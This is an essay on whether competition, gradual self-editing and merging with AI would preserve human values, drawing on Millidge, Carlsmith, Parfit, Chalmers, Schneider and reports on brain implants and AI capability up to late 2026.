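Repeating the engineers' game shows why friendship can be an advantage. Suppose the engineer and a colleague decide every week whether to help each other. As before, each scores 3 if both help and 2 if neither does, and someone who takes help without giving any scores 4. If she cheats this way and he never helps her again, she gains one point that week and loses one in every later week. She comes out ahead only if she expects to work with him for less than one more week after that.

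Millidge lists six conditions under which competition tends to produce values like ours. He also considers how advanced AIs might fail to meet them.

| Condition | Why it favours human-like values | What might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Several agents together can restrain a bully | One agent could become much stronger than the rest |
| Gains for both sides | Cooperation is worth more than fighting | Agents with one fixed goal each may have little to trade |
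| A need to prevent cheating | Many values exist to discourage it | Agents that can read each other's minds may not need them |
| Memory and reputation | A cheat pays for it later | AIs may remember better than people do |
| Good communication | Agents can negotiate | AIs may communicate much faster |
| Limited computing power | A simple rule, such as not stealing, saves effort | A powerful mind could work out each case separately |

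The changes to memory and communication would make cooperation easier, so Millidge expects AIs to cooperate more than people do, perhaps much more. Unequal power would be a problem only if it became extreme. An agent with ten times the power of any other can beat each of them separately, but 20 of them together could still beat it.

He also doubts that agents will remain separate, which is an assumption behind all six conditions. Two AIs that wanted different things might merge instead of trading. Over time, merged minds might grow very large and contain specialised parts, like liver cells, which don't have to do everything that a free-living cell does. This would bring back Bostrom's worry about outsourcing, because such parts could cooperate almost perfectly without having friendships.

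### Friends who calculate

Several commenters on the published talk accepted that cooperation is beneficial but denied that it has to involve anything like friendship. One of them separates three reasons for treating someone as a friend: caring about her for her own sake, habit formed because doing so has been useful before, and working out each time that it is still useful. Evolution gave people the first motive, and it is hard to lose. Habits are much weaker. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years but switched soon after somebody suggested a better one.

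All three people would help the engineer while she was useful to them. If she fell ill and could never work again, the calculating colleague would stop visiting at once, and the habitual one would stop when he realized he no longer had a reason to go. Only the real friend would keep visiting. Millidge's argument explains why competition would reward the visits before her illness, but it doesn't explain why competition would reward the later ones, which are what make the friendship valuable.

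The same goes for the other drives. A capable planner doesn't need curiosity, because she can decide to spend every tenth day on something unfamiliar. She doesn't have to feel angry at a cheat if she can see that punishing him will discourage others. Another commenter thinks AIs could do well in the environments they are likely to face without a recognisable version of any drive on the list. A third thinks evolution could have given a social, tool-using animal instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

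Calculation uses computing power, however, which is why Millidge included a limited supply of it among his conditions. Someone who considers every week whether to betray each of her colleagues has less time for her work. She may also make mistakes, since the consequences of a betrayal are hard to foresee. Colleagues who knew how she thought would be reluctant to rely on her in a crisis, when she would gain the most by cheating, and might prefer a partner who would never consider it.

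If agents could see each other's thoughts, they could tell who really cared about them and who was only calculating, and choose their partners accordingly. Mind-reading could therefore help real friends, although Millidge expects that it would leave many human values without a purpose. But a person could get the same trust without liking her partners, by signing a contract with severe penalties or having an engineer install a rule that made her unable to cheat.

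Human traits are safer in enhanced people than in newly designed AIs in one respect. A company building an AI may leave out the capacity for friendship if it decides the AI doesn't need it, but a person already has that capacity and would have to pay to remove it. She would also risk damaging something she needs, as happened to Damasio's patients when brain injuries dulled their emotions. If people who chose friends by calculation did only slightly better than people who felt real friendship, many might never bother with the edit. But they would lose this protection if editing became cheap and safe, or if uploads who had already made the change copied themselves fast enough.

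Cooperation may also leave some people out. Corporations have reputations and keep many of their agreements, but one commenter would consider a world that contained only corporations dead. Another points to how people have treated other species. In what appears to be his own reply, Millidge agrees that competition doesn't always produce goodness. He claims only that it can, and that it did in human evolution. He also accepts that widespread cooperation between AIs need not include humans. Enhanced people might likewise cooperate closely with one another and have little reason to include someone who had refused every enhancement.

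### What unrestrained competition might leave

Carlsmith considers what a world would contain if selection constantly favoured agents that want power and growth for their own sake. He worries that when people push very hard for one thing, they usually lose whatever is merely correlated with it. A trait would be fairly safe only if it could not be separated from success. He is unsure which traits those are, and his guesses differ from trait to trait.

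Consciousness perhaps has the best chance of surviving, if it comes with any mind that can model itself and the world. Even an agent that wanted only to grow would need such a mind to build spaceships and solve new problems. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, but it might survive if it is closely tied to getting what one wants, since these agents would still want things and sometimes get them.

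Some people hope that beauty would survive because well-made things, such as gazelles, tend to be beautiful. Carlsmith replies that missiles are not that beautiful and that factories are only "okay". Love might survive as cooperation, but he notes that people are often unkind to those too weak to offer anything in return. The competitive world he describes might at least not be dull, because no strategy is best everywhere. A shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land, so different ways of life might keep replacing one another.

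The result might resemble wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying, and it would probably still have wars. Carlsmith thinks it could be all right, but he concludes that nobody should simply let it happen, because it could plausibly be very bad.

By his test, experience looks more likely to survive than leisure. If experience comes with the kind of thinking that difficult work requires, an employer couldn't remove it without losing the work. Leisure takes up hours that a rival could spend working, and only the part that restores people or keeps a team together makes up for those hours. Hanson's uploads would have both kinds of useful leisure, and they might sing very well, but they would probably lack time that is of no use to anyone else, such as an afternoon spent learning an instrument badly.

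Experience could survive competition but be painful or boring, so its survival alone would not be good news. Hanson's workers enjoy their lives largely because employers chose people who like to work. If frightened or miserable workers did better at some job, competition would favour them instead. The engineer might then have to keep even the feelings she hated, because rivals who kept theirs would outcompete her.

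## Can a series of reasonable steps end in a loss no one would have chosen?

If a clinic offered the engineer one operation to end her need for sleep, her boredom, her grief and her wish to sing in a choir, she would probably refuse. But she might accept a small edit every few months, each with a modest gain at work, until the edits added up to the same result. Value drift is a gradual change in what a person cares about that their earlier self would not have approved. It is most troubling when each version of the engineer approves the next edit, but the first version would not have agreed to become the last.

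There is no contradiction in this, because each version of the engineer judges only the next step. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cara, Ann must be taller than Cara, but approving each step doesn't commit the engineer to approving the total change. She could go wrong even if her standards never changed, because each loss seemed too small to worry about. Each edit could also slightly change the standards by which she judged the next one, which is harder to guard against.

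### What a hundred edits would leave

Suppose each edit keeps 99 per cent of what the engineer valued just before it. After two edits she has 99 per cent of 99 per cent, or about 98 per cent, of what she originally valued. If the losses keep multiplying, she has half left after 69 edits and about 37 per cent after 100. A small difference in the share each edit keeps therefore makes a large difference to what is left after many edits.

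| Kept at each edit | Left after 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Suppose also that she refuses any edit that would make her lose more than 5 per cent of what she values. She accepts every edit in the 99 per cent row if she compares herself with who she was last month, but she stops after five if she compares herself with who she was at the start, because the sixth would leave her with 94 per cent.

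Nobody can really count values like this, and the losses might not multiply. If every edit affected the same tenth of what she cared about, she would keep the other nine tenths no matter how many edits she had. She would also gain new values as she lost old ones, and might come to love her work more than she had loved singing.

The direction of the edits matters too. If each edit moved her one step towards or away from work at random, she would typically be about ten steps from where she began after 100 edits, because most would cancel out. If they all moved her towards work, she would be 100 steps away. Competition would tend to produce the second pattern, because she would choose the edits that helped her compete.

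### Gandhi and the pill

In 2012 Scott Alexander imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi would refuse it even for $1 million, because he doesn't want people to die and knows that he would kill them. But suppose he is offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by only 1 per cent. He takes this one, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving lives.

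Alexander supposes that Gandhi is paid to take pills, each of which removes one point of his original 100 points of pacifism, so that a hundred pills would leave him with no reluctance to kill. After careful thought, Gandhi would go down to 95 per cent for $5 million, but no further. But the man who decides about the sixth pill has only 95 per cent of the original Gandhi's pacifism, and 90 per cent seems acceptable to him. When he reaches 90, 85 seems acceptable, and eventually he is killing everyone he meets.

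Refusing even the first pill would be safe, but Gandhi would give up a million dollars to avoid a change that hardly anyone could detect. Alexander suggests that he choose a stopping point in advance and set a penalty for passing it. Gandhi could give a friend the things he treasures most, with instructions to destroy them if he took more than five pills. He might still want a sixth pill after five, but he would have a strong reason to refuse it.

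A stopping point works better if it stands out from the alternatives. In Alexander's other example, he is playing a computer game the night before work. At midnight he wants ten more minutes, at ten past he wants another ten, and he is still playing at sunrise. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can later tell himself that the real choice is between stopping then and playing all night, because ten past is no better a place to stop than twenty past. Similarly, the engineer might find it easier to keep a rule against any edit to her feelings for other people than a rule allowing twelve, because a later version of her could always ask why not thirteen.

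She might lose more by stopping than Gandhi does. He only gives up another million dollars, but she could lose her job to a colleague with no such rule. The friend who was supposed to hold her to her rule might also be editing himself, and could gradually lose interest in enforcing it.

### Would it still be her?

Some philosophers think that enough edits could end the engineer's existence, so that somebody else would enjoy the promotion. Derek Parfit studied how much change a person can survive by imagining ranges of cases, each only slightly different from the next. In his Physical Spectrum (Parfit 1987), exact duplicates replace a larger share of the cells in Parfit's brain and body from one case to the next, from none to all. In the Psychological Spectrum, the mind changes step by step instead. According to Pomona College's class notes, *Parfit’s combined spectrum*, each range leads people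 to think that the person at one end is the same as the person at the other.

Parfit's Combined Spectrum is a thought experiment in which his body and mind change together, step by step, until the person at the far end is just like the film star Greta Garbo. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote his view that this person clearly "would not be me", yet no single step seems large enough to have killed him.

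Parfit concluded that the question of whether someone has survived does not always have an answer. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he compares people with nations, whose identity over time consists in continuities that can be stronger or weaker. A historian who knew everything that changed in England in 1066 would have nothing more to discover about whether it was still the same nation afterwards. In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), Parfit argues that survival could always be a yes-or-no matter only if each person involved something like an indivisible soul, and he denies that such things exist.

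If Parfit is right, there may be no single edit at which the engineer ceases to exist, which would make a stopping point harder to defend. He held that the moral weight of identity depends on how strong the psychological continuity is between earlier and later selves, so a much later self might fairly ask why a promise made by someone so different should bind her.

Chalmers uses a similar series to argue that a person could survive uploading. He imagines that engineers replace 1 per cent of a man's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. The first replacement seems very unlikely to kill him, since people lose neurons every day and survive. If he survives each month, he is still there after 100 months, when no brain tissue remains. Chalmers accepts that a critic could say the man survives a little less each month, but he finds it very plausible that the man survives at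 least as much as anyone survives many years of ordinary life. He extends the argument to enhancements that replace a person's whole way of thinking, provided each stage is reasonably continuous with the one before.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, replies that he could probably survive having 1 per cent of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive head injuries of about that size. It doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike Lego, silicon circuits would do the work of the neurons, but Weir says this helps Chalmers only if doing the same work is enough to keep a person in existence, which is what Chalmers needs to prove.

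Replacing parts slowly might still be safer than replacing them all at once. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, points out that a car with a few new parts is the same car, but a mechanic who replaced every part overnight would give the owner a different one. He thinks this is because a thing lasts only if its earlier states play a large enough part in causing its later ones, and they play a much larger part when replacement is gradual. If he is right, wanting to survive gives the engineer a reason to change slowly. But slow change also makes value drift harder to notice. And unlike the circuits in Chalmers's example, which are meant to leave a person's values alone, her edits are meant to change how she works.

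### Enhancements that might end the person

Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, argues that a person should find out which of her properties are essential before changing any. An espresso machine, for example, is still the same machine after being turned off, but not after it melts. If an enhancement removed one of the engineer's essential properties, the sharper mind would belong to somebody else, and knowingly choosing the enhancement would be "tantamount to suicide".

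Many advocates of radical enhancement think that a person is essentially a pattern of memories and other mental features. Schneider tests this idea with an example from the 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He grows up to be an officer who remembers the flogging, and later a general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines who is the same person, the officer is the same person as both the boy and the general, yet the boy and the general are different people, which is impossible.

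A defender of the pattern view could say that a chain of overlapping memories is enough for a person to survive. Schneider allows that gradual change might preserve a person, and she suggests that edits which mimic the brain's natural changes should be safe. But she says the defender must explain which larger changes break the chain. On this view, erasing a whole childhood would remove something essential, while repairing ageing cells would not. It is unclear whether erasing a bad relationship or adding a new sense would, and the path to a radically enhanced mind may consist mostly of such cases.

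Schneider also argues that an exact copy on another planet would not be the original person, even if the scanner destroyed the original. She infers that someone whose neurons had all been replaced would be a copy too. She thinks it would be absurd to name the percentage of neurons at which the person became a copy, and concludes that something is deeply wrong with the pattern view. Parfit also found no dividing line, but he concluded that survival comes in degrees. Schneider's argument depends on her claim that the copy is not the original person, which philosophers dispute. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teleportation into new matter, and 31 per cent thought it would be death.

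Weir argues that advocates of radical enhancement face a problem whichever theory of the person they choose. They want to become enhanced beings so that they themselves can enjoy it. To show that they would survive the change, they usually say that a person is only a pattern, which an upload could preserve. But Parfit argued that if a person is only a pattern, it doesn't matter much whether a future person is oneself.

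Weir explains why with a thought experiment in which engineers copy a woman's mind onto a computer and destroy her brain. On the pattern view, the upload is her. If they instead copy her mind onto two computers, the uploads cannot both be her, because they are two separate people, and neither has a better claim to be her than the other. So she no longer exists, even though the copying that preserved her in the first case has now succeeded twice. It would be strange to welcome the first procedure and dread the second. What matters must therefore be that the pattern continues, not that the later person is her.

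The philosopher Ernest Sosa objects that someone who loves cubes should not stop loving them on learning that they are just six-sided solids with square faces. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness can reasonably lose interest when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Weir's comparison fits people who care about survival because they believe in something like a soul. But many people don't believe in souls and still want to be alive next year, and Weir has to say that they are confused or that they secretly do believe in something like a soul.

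His practical advice is less controversial. If the pattern is what matters, a person should keep as much of it as she can. If something like a soul matters, she should change as little as possible, because nobody knows how to track it and she could lose it by accident. His argument concerns replacing the whole nervous system, and he leaves open how far it applies to milder changes. A treatment that shortened the engineer's sleep would give her much less reason to worry than uploading would.

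### Why the survivors' confidence proves little

Chalmers predicts that gradual uploading would persuade most people that those who go through it survive, because uploaded friends and relatives would seem unchanged. He is probably right about what people would believe. But *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) points out that an upload would have all the original's memories and would probably believe it was the same person whether or not it was. Its claim to have survived would therefore be no evidence that it had. Turner and Schneider want regulators to require sellers of brain enhancements to tell buyers about the dispute over survival, as drug companies must disclose medical risks.

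Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, argues that selection would favour the belief that a person can survive as a digital copy. Suppose Mary holds this belief and Bob doesn't. Mary stores many backups in different places, and one is restored whenever she has a fatal accident. Each restored Mary shares her belief and makes more backups. Bob makes none and eventually dies. After enough time, nearly everyone alive would agree with Mary, even if the first Mary had died when her brain was scanned.

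Some philosophers doubt that uploads would have beliefs at all, so Mandik uses the word "quasi-belief" for any state that affects behaviour as a belief does. His argument therefore holds even if the uploads are not conscious. A world full of confident copies could contain no conscious beings, which is the uninhabited society Bostrom feared.

The competition would also favour people who thought they could survive as uploads with less information. Mandik cites one estimate that a human brain holds about 10^15 bits, and a proposal that a single terabyte, about 8 × 10^12 bits, would be enough to record someone's personality, memories and values. Someone who accepted the smaller figure could store about 125 copies of herself in the space a more cautious person needed for one. In computer simulations of evolution, smaller digital organisms have beaten larger ones in this way. So even if each generation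 of uploads was sure its copies lacked nothing important, the copies might contain less and less of the original people.

Mandik thinks the arguments for and against surviving an upload are about equally good, and he doesn't claim that Mary is right. He suggests that she might reasonably value her copies as people value their children or the future of their species. Valuing them this way is a good reason to make copies, but not to believe that she will live on as one of them. In *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, Schneider and Mandik (2018) compare his daring attitude with the more cautious view that people should not enhance themselves until somebody has confirmed that consciousness would survive.

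The same difficulty arises when values drift without uploading. If the engineer's colleagues have all had 100 edits and say they are happy with the result, their answers reflect the values the edits gave them. They can reliably tell her whether the edits cause headaches, but not whether she should want to become like them.

### Growing up, learning and going back

An eight-year-old might be dismayed to learn that at 40 she will hardly ever play and will choose to spend her evenings talking. She will change a little each year without ever agreeing to become that adult, but few adults think something terrible has happened to them. So a change isn't necessarily bad just because an earlier self would have objected to it.

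The engineer will also change over the next 30 years without any edits, so we should compare her edited self with the person she would otherwise become. If she would keep 60 per cent of her present values without the edits and 37 per cent with them, the edits would account for a loss of 23 percentage points, not 63.

But a child has never enjoyed an adult conversation, so she is a poor judge of adult life. The engineer has had both long days at work and free evenings, so she can judge much better what she would lose. The contrast with growing up is not complete, since work changes people too. After ten years of 90-hour weeks, the engineer might stop missing her friends even without an edit.

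Some drift is learning. If the engineer gives up a hobby because she discovers she only did it to impress people, her earlier self might have agreed if she had known this. Gandhi's pills are different, because he learns nothing about killing from taking them. An edit can also make learning possible. Someone whose fear of dogs disappeared might spend time with dogs and find that she liked them.

It can be hard to tell learning from damage. Schneider and Mandik imagine people in 2250 who have made themselves vastly more intelligent and say they have solved the great problems of philosophy. They beg unenhanced people to catch up, but their solutions sound like gibberish to the unenhanced, who can't tell whether the enhanced people have understood something new or their engineers made a mistake. The unenhanced could find out what it is like to agree by enhancing themselves, but if the new way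 of thinking is faulty, they would then share the fault.

Reversible edits are safer, as with the surgeon who reduced her fear for only one operation, but how they are reversed matters. If the engineer undoes only her fortieth edit, she still judges it with the other 39 in place. To get her original view, she would have to switch them all off for a while, and arrange this in advance, because her later self might see no reason to do it. She could, for example, agree that every edit will lapse after a year unless she renews it during two weeks without any of them.

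An upload could consult a copy of herself saved ten years earlier, but that copy would know nothing about the friends she had made or what she had learned since. It might object to changes that it would have accepted if it had lived through the same years. A good rule would let the copy ask for reasons without giving it a veto over every change.

### Which worries remain

After these replies, the engineer has little reason to fear every change her present self would reject, because avoiding them all would rule out growing up. Losses merely too small to notice are a real problem, but one she can manage. She could write down what she cares about now and read the list before each edit.

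The list would not help against edits that change her standards, since she might read it in ten years and feel only mild curiosity about the woman who wrote it. The worry is strongest when she chooses such edits for the pay and cannot reverse them. She can learn from higher pay what her employer wants, but it gives her no new reason to think that friendship or free time matters less. An edit chosen for pay is therefore unlikely to reflect learning, and if it is permanent, she has no way to check. Competition also makes it harder to stop at a point she chose in advance.

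None of the replies settles whether she would survive very large changes. The comparison with growing up assumes that the child and the adult are the same person, and reversing an edit helps her only if she survived it. This uncertainty matters most if she uploads herself or replaces much of her brain. With smaller edits, she can be fairly confident that she will still exist, but she may no longer want the life she was working for.

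## Would merging with AI protect the values it is meant to protect?

Some people in the technology industry want humans to merge with AI because they expect machines to run the world otherwise. Someone who shares that fear might still wonder how much of her a merger would keep. Her brain may be too slow to keep up if it stays in the combined system, but replacing it may destroy what she wanted to protect. She could instead leave her brain as it is and let AI compete on her behalf, but then other people would no longer need her work and might stop caring about her interests.

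### The case for merging

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued for merging with AI in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He expected people to build superhuman AI unless they destroyed themselves first. He argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so everyone should want "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". Otherwise, he wrote, humans might be only a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Altman thought a merger could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot.

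Altman also thought the merger had already begun. He wrote that phones tell people what to do and social media feeds determine how they feel. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist, and suggested that he had lost his attention span. His experience counts against merging as a way to protect a person's values, because the software had drawn him into habits he disliked. Altman could reply that a successful merger would be different, and he did write that people still had to work out what one would look like.

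His argument about conflict also leaves out rivalry among people who have merged with AI. If the engineer and her colleague each merged with an AI, they would still want the same promotion.

Elon Musk, who thinks people must merge with AI or become obsolete, is more interested in speed. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that he predicted the company's users would soon be "vastly exceeding the world record by orders of magnitude" for sending data from the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects tiny robots to link people's brains to the cloud and human intelligence to grow a millionfold by 2045.

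The most recent version of the case is a manifesto, *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026). Pugnet argues that AI is improving quickly while people still direct it through keyboards and screens, so their ability to govern it is falling behind. Pugnet thinks restraining AI from outside can work for only a few years, and proposes using brain-computer interfaces to connect human values to the machine directly, during the brief period when people can still do this on their own terms. The interfaces would show engineers how the brain works so that they could design AI like it, provide recordings from which AI could learn what people want, and speed up communication between a person and a machine. Only the last of these uses requires anyone to merge. An AI company could pursue the other two by recording volunteers without altering their minds.

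### What implants can do in late 2026

No interface on sale has reliably raised people above normal human ability in real-world conditions, according to a November 2026 report by RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations (described in Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation*, 2026). The experts consulted for the report expect the first real enhancement to be in controlling external devices, and they think cognitive improvements will have to wait for a deeper understanding of the brain.

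An accident in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh from the neck down, and in January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. *The Merge*, Vance's article for LIFE magazine, describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it. Arbaugh loves video games, and his paralysis had taken them from him, so an interface can restore leisure as well as put it under pressure.

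In November 2026, US regulators let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. The company had worked with more than 30 participants by then. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* describes the implant as still experimental. In March 2026, China became the first country to approve an implant for commercial use, according to *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper by the staff of NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology.

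Implants have restored speech and typing too. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a participant who typed 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 per cent of words. Paradromics (2026), another implant company, announced that a woman with motor neuron disease had used its device to talk to her grandchildren on the phone. In a Neuralink trial, an implant turned words a patient imagined saying into sound, in the patient's voice from before the illness (Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*). These results matter a great deal to people who can't speak or move, but a healthy office worker can already talk and can probably type about twice as fast as the participant did.

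Sending information into the brain is much harder. Kozai (2026), in *Aren't you worried about mind control?*, compares electrical stimulation to putting a charge on the wires that run to every office in a building, so that everyone notices something has happened but nobody knows what it means. When researchers stimulate the area for touch, one electrode may produce buzzing, another tapping and a third a feeling of cold. In the area for sight, electrodes produce spots of light that don't form a picture. An AI could communicate with the engineer far more effectively through her screen.

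Newer companies hope to avoid these limits. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with $252 million (Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* predicts that AI will help by inferring people's intentions from weak, noisy signals, and calls the project "an ambitious idea" that has yet to become a product. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) notes that even 1,000 electrodes pick up at most 0.001 per cent of the brain, enough to steer a cursor but not to follow a thought. Aleph has used ultrasound to map blood vessels through a living person's skull, and hopes to detect brain activity from changes in blood flow.

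A healthy person who got an implant today would be taking a risk for no proven benefit. NSCEB's staff report that many implants fail after the first year, often because the signal weakens or the battery runs down. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that safety studies are small, sometimes count the same patients twice and do too little long-term follow-up. Research still concentrates on restoring lost abilities. *Sensory Restoration via Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Tran, 2026) selects 31 of the field's most important sources, 21 of which are about restoring outputs such as movement and speech.

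### How fast can anyone send a thought?

Musk and Pugnet both assume that a faster connection would let people keep up with AI. Researchers measure the speed of such connections in bits per second. One bit is enough to pick between two equally likely options, and ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| All the senses, into the brain | About 1,000,000,000 |
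| A Neuralink implant's wireless link | About 1,000,000 |
| A Paradromics implant, on the company's own benchmark | Over 200 |
| Speech | About 39 |
| Some Neuralink users, moving a cursor | Over 10 |
| Able-bodied people using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| The best implant user in a 2017 study | 3.7 |

The cursor and mouse figures come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the 2017 record from Popular Science, and the benchmark from Paradromics' *Think Fast*. Implant users now perform almost as well as healthy people or slightly better. But the rate has only about tripled since 2017, so the increase of several orders of magnitude that Musk predicted has not happened yet.

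The implant's radio doesn't seem to limit users. A Neuralink device records roughly 200 million bits a second and compresses them to about a million for transmission (*Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026)). Software then reduces that to about ten bits a second of cursor movement. The compression probably loses some useful detail, but the link still carries 100,000 times as much data as the user's choices contain.

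A more basic limit may lie in the brain. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by Zheng and Meister, who found that people handle about ten bits of task-relevant information a second, whether they are typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. A typist's choice of key counts towards this figure because it changes the text, but slight differences in how they press the same key do not. Zheng and Meister suggest, half in jest, that typing through a vastly improved Neuralink might one day be about as fast as making a phone call. If they are right, most of the capacity of a channel that carries 200 bits a second would go unused, because its user could not think of what to say that quickly.

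*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the source of the figures for speech and the senses, cites an objection to this figure by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the nervous system. A tennis player adjusts dozens of muscles during a serve without choosing what each should do. An interface that used this ability might let someone control a robot's body extremely well. But deciding which of three business plans an AI should carry out is deliberate thought, the part of the work that advocates of merging most want people to keep.

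### If the brain stays

An OpenAI employee known as roon argued in June 2026 that the biological part of a merged mind would slow down the whole. A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how much. Suppose the engineer does a share h of each project at her normal speed, and an AI does the rest k times as fast as she would. The project then goes faster by a factor of:

**1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)**

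The table shows the result when she keeps 5 per cent of the work.

| Speed of the AI, compared with hers | Engineer and AI together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 16.8 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 times | 1,000 times |

If a woman works with an AI but must still do herself the tasks that took 5% of her time when she worked alone, the pair can work at most 20 times as fast as she could alone, however fast the AI becomes. If an implant cut the time she spends on those tasks by a fifth by sparing her the typing, the limit would rise to 25. She would still lose badly to a rival firm that had no human in the process.

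The table assumes that the AI can do her share as well as she can, and in late 2026 it often can't. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3 per cent for its best public model. Working alone, that model would fall short on nearly six projects in ten, however quickly it finished them. It would be well worth waiting for a slower human partner who could fix some of those.

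She may not have this advantage for long. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, with the figure doubling about every 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would multiply it by ten, to nearly seven working weeks. These are mostly software tasks, and models fail half the time on tasks of that length, so there is still work for someone who can tell good results from bad. Roon's objection is weak for many kinds of work now, but it is getting stronger quickly.

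None of these failures shows that the engineer needs an implant. She adds judgement, which she can supply through a keyboard, as people who check an AI's work already do.

Advocates of merging could answer that the human part needn't do a fixed share of the work. A company's board may meet six times a year, and the staff keep working between meetings. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay in favour of merging, imagines everyone as the chief executive of a huge organisation of AIs that works day and night. If the engineer spent one hour directing a project that would take her 10,000 hours alone, the limit would be 10,000 times her own speed rather than 20 times.

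This is a good reply to the charge of slowness, but it makes the fast connection less important. Indicating which of 1,024 plans she chose takes only ten bits, so she could do it in about a second, but understanding the plans might take her a month. She could save time by relying on the AI's summary, though the AI would then have a lot of influence over her choice.

### If the brain goes

Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of machines will probably have to give up their biological core entirely in the long run. They could do this at once by uploading, or gradually by merging with AI and replacing one slow part after another. Whether anyone would be left to protect depends partly on whether experience would survive the change.

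Chalmers argues that a person's conscious experience would probably survive the replacement of her neurons if the new parts did exactly the same job. Suppose an engineer has her neurons replaced one at a time. She behaves just as before and still says that she is conscious. Her experience might vanish suddenly, fade gradually or continue. A sudden end seems very unlikely, because replacing one tiny part would have to take her from a full mental life to none. If her experience faded, at some stage she would see only in black and white but sincerely believe she was seeing colours. She would be deeply wrong about her own mind while reasoning as well as ever. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her experience would probably continue.

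An exact replacement could also make her think faster, since silicon can run faster than neurons. A copy that thought just as she does, but a thousand times as fast, might keep all her values. But her social life would suffer, because the week between two choir practices would seem to last 19 years unless the other singers had sped up too.

Speed might not be enough, because an AI built for a job could still do it better than a fast human mind. To match that AI, the engineer would have to accept parts that did something different from the originals, and Chalmers's argument about experience doesn't cover those. Replacements that change nothing are the safest for her, but those that would help her most at work are also the most likely to change what she cares about. The doubts about whether a person survives such large changes would also apply to her.

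Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, thinks the result of merging would no longer be human. Uploads would have no bodies, would never age and could pass memories and personality traits to one another. Torres expects the boundaries between them to dissolve until they form one hive mind, and proposes the name "digital posthumans" for the new species. The hive mind prediction goes too far, because people who can share their memories may not want to, just as few people who keep a diary publish it. The wider point, that the result would not be human, is harder to answer. Altman offers merging as a way for humanity to survive, but if what survives has no body, no old age and no private memories, he needs to explain why it still counts as humanity.

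### Letting machines do the competing

Carlsmith's distinction between labour and the values that direct it suggests a way to avoid both halves of the dilemma. He also distinguishes both from the things that are valued. When parents hire a guard for their children, for example, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what is valued. All three overlap in most people's working lives, because people work largely to support themselves, but the three can be separate.

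Carlsmith is convinced that biological humans will eventually be unable to compete at almost any kind of work, but that doesn't mean human values will lose out. He describes a future in which everyone has an AI assistant that earns money, fights when necessary, protects its owner and brings back resources for the owner to use. An engineer could sleep eight hours a night while her AI agents kept working. She would have no competitive reason to give up sleep, grief or boredom, because none of them would reduce her agents' output. Carlsmith admits that this is a strange picture with a lot wrong with it, but he thinks part of it is worth taking seriously.

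Merging with AI would bring burdens that a rival might avoid. Getting an AI to pursue what its owner values may be harder than getting it to pursue something easy to measure, such as clicks. Researchers call this extra burden an alignment tax, and a rival who didn't care what their AI pursued would avoid it. Owners with bodies also need food, clean air and protection in a war, while an AI that works for nobody can spend its whole income on growth.

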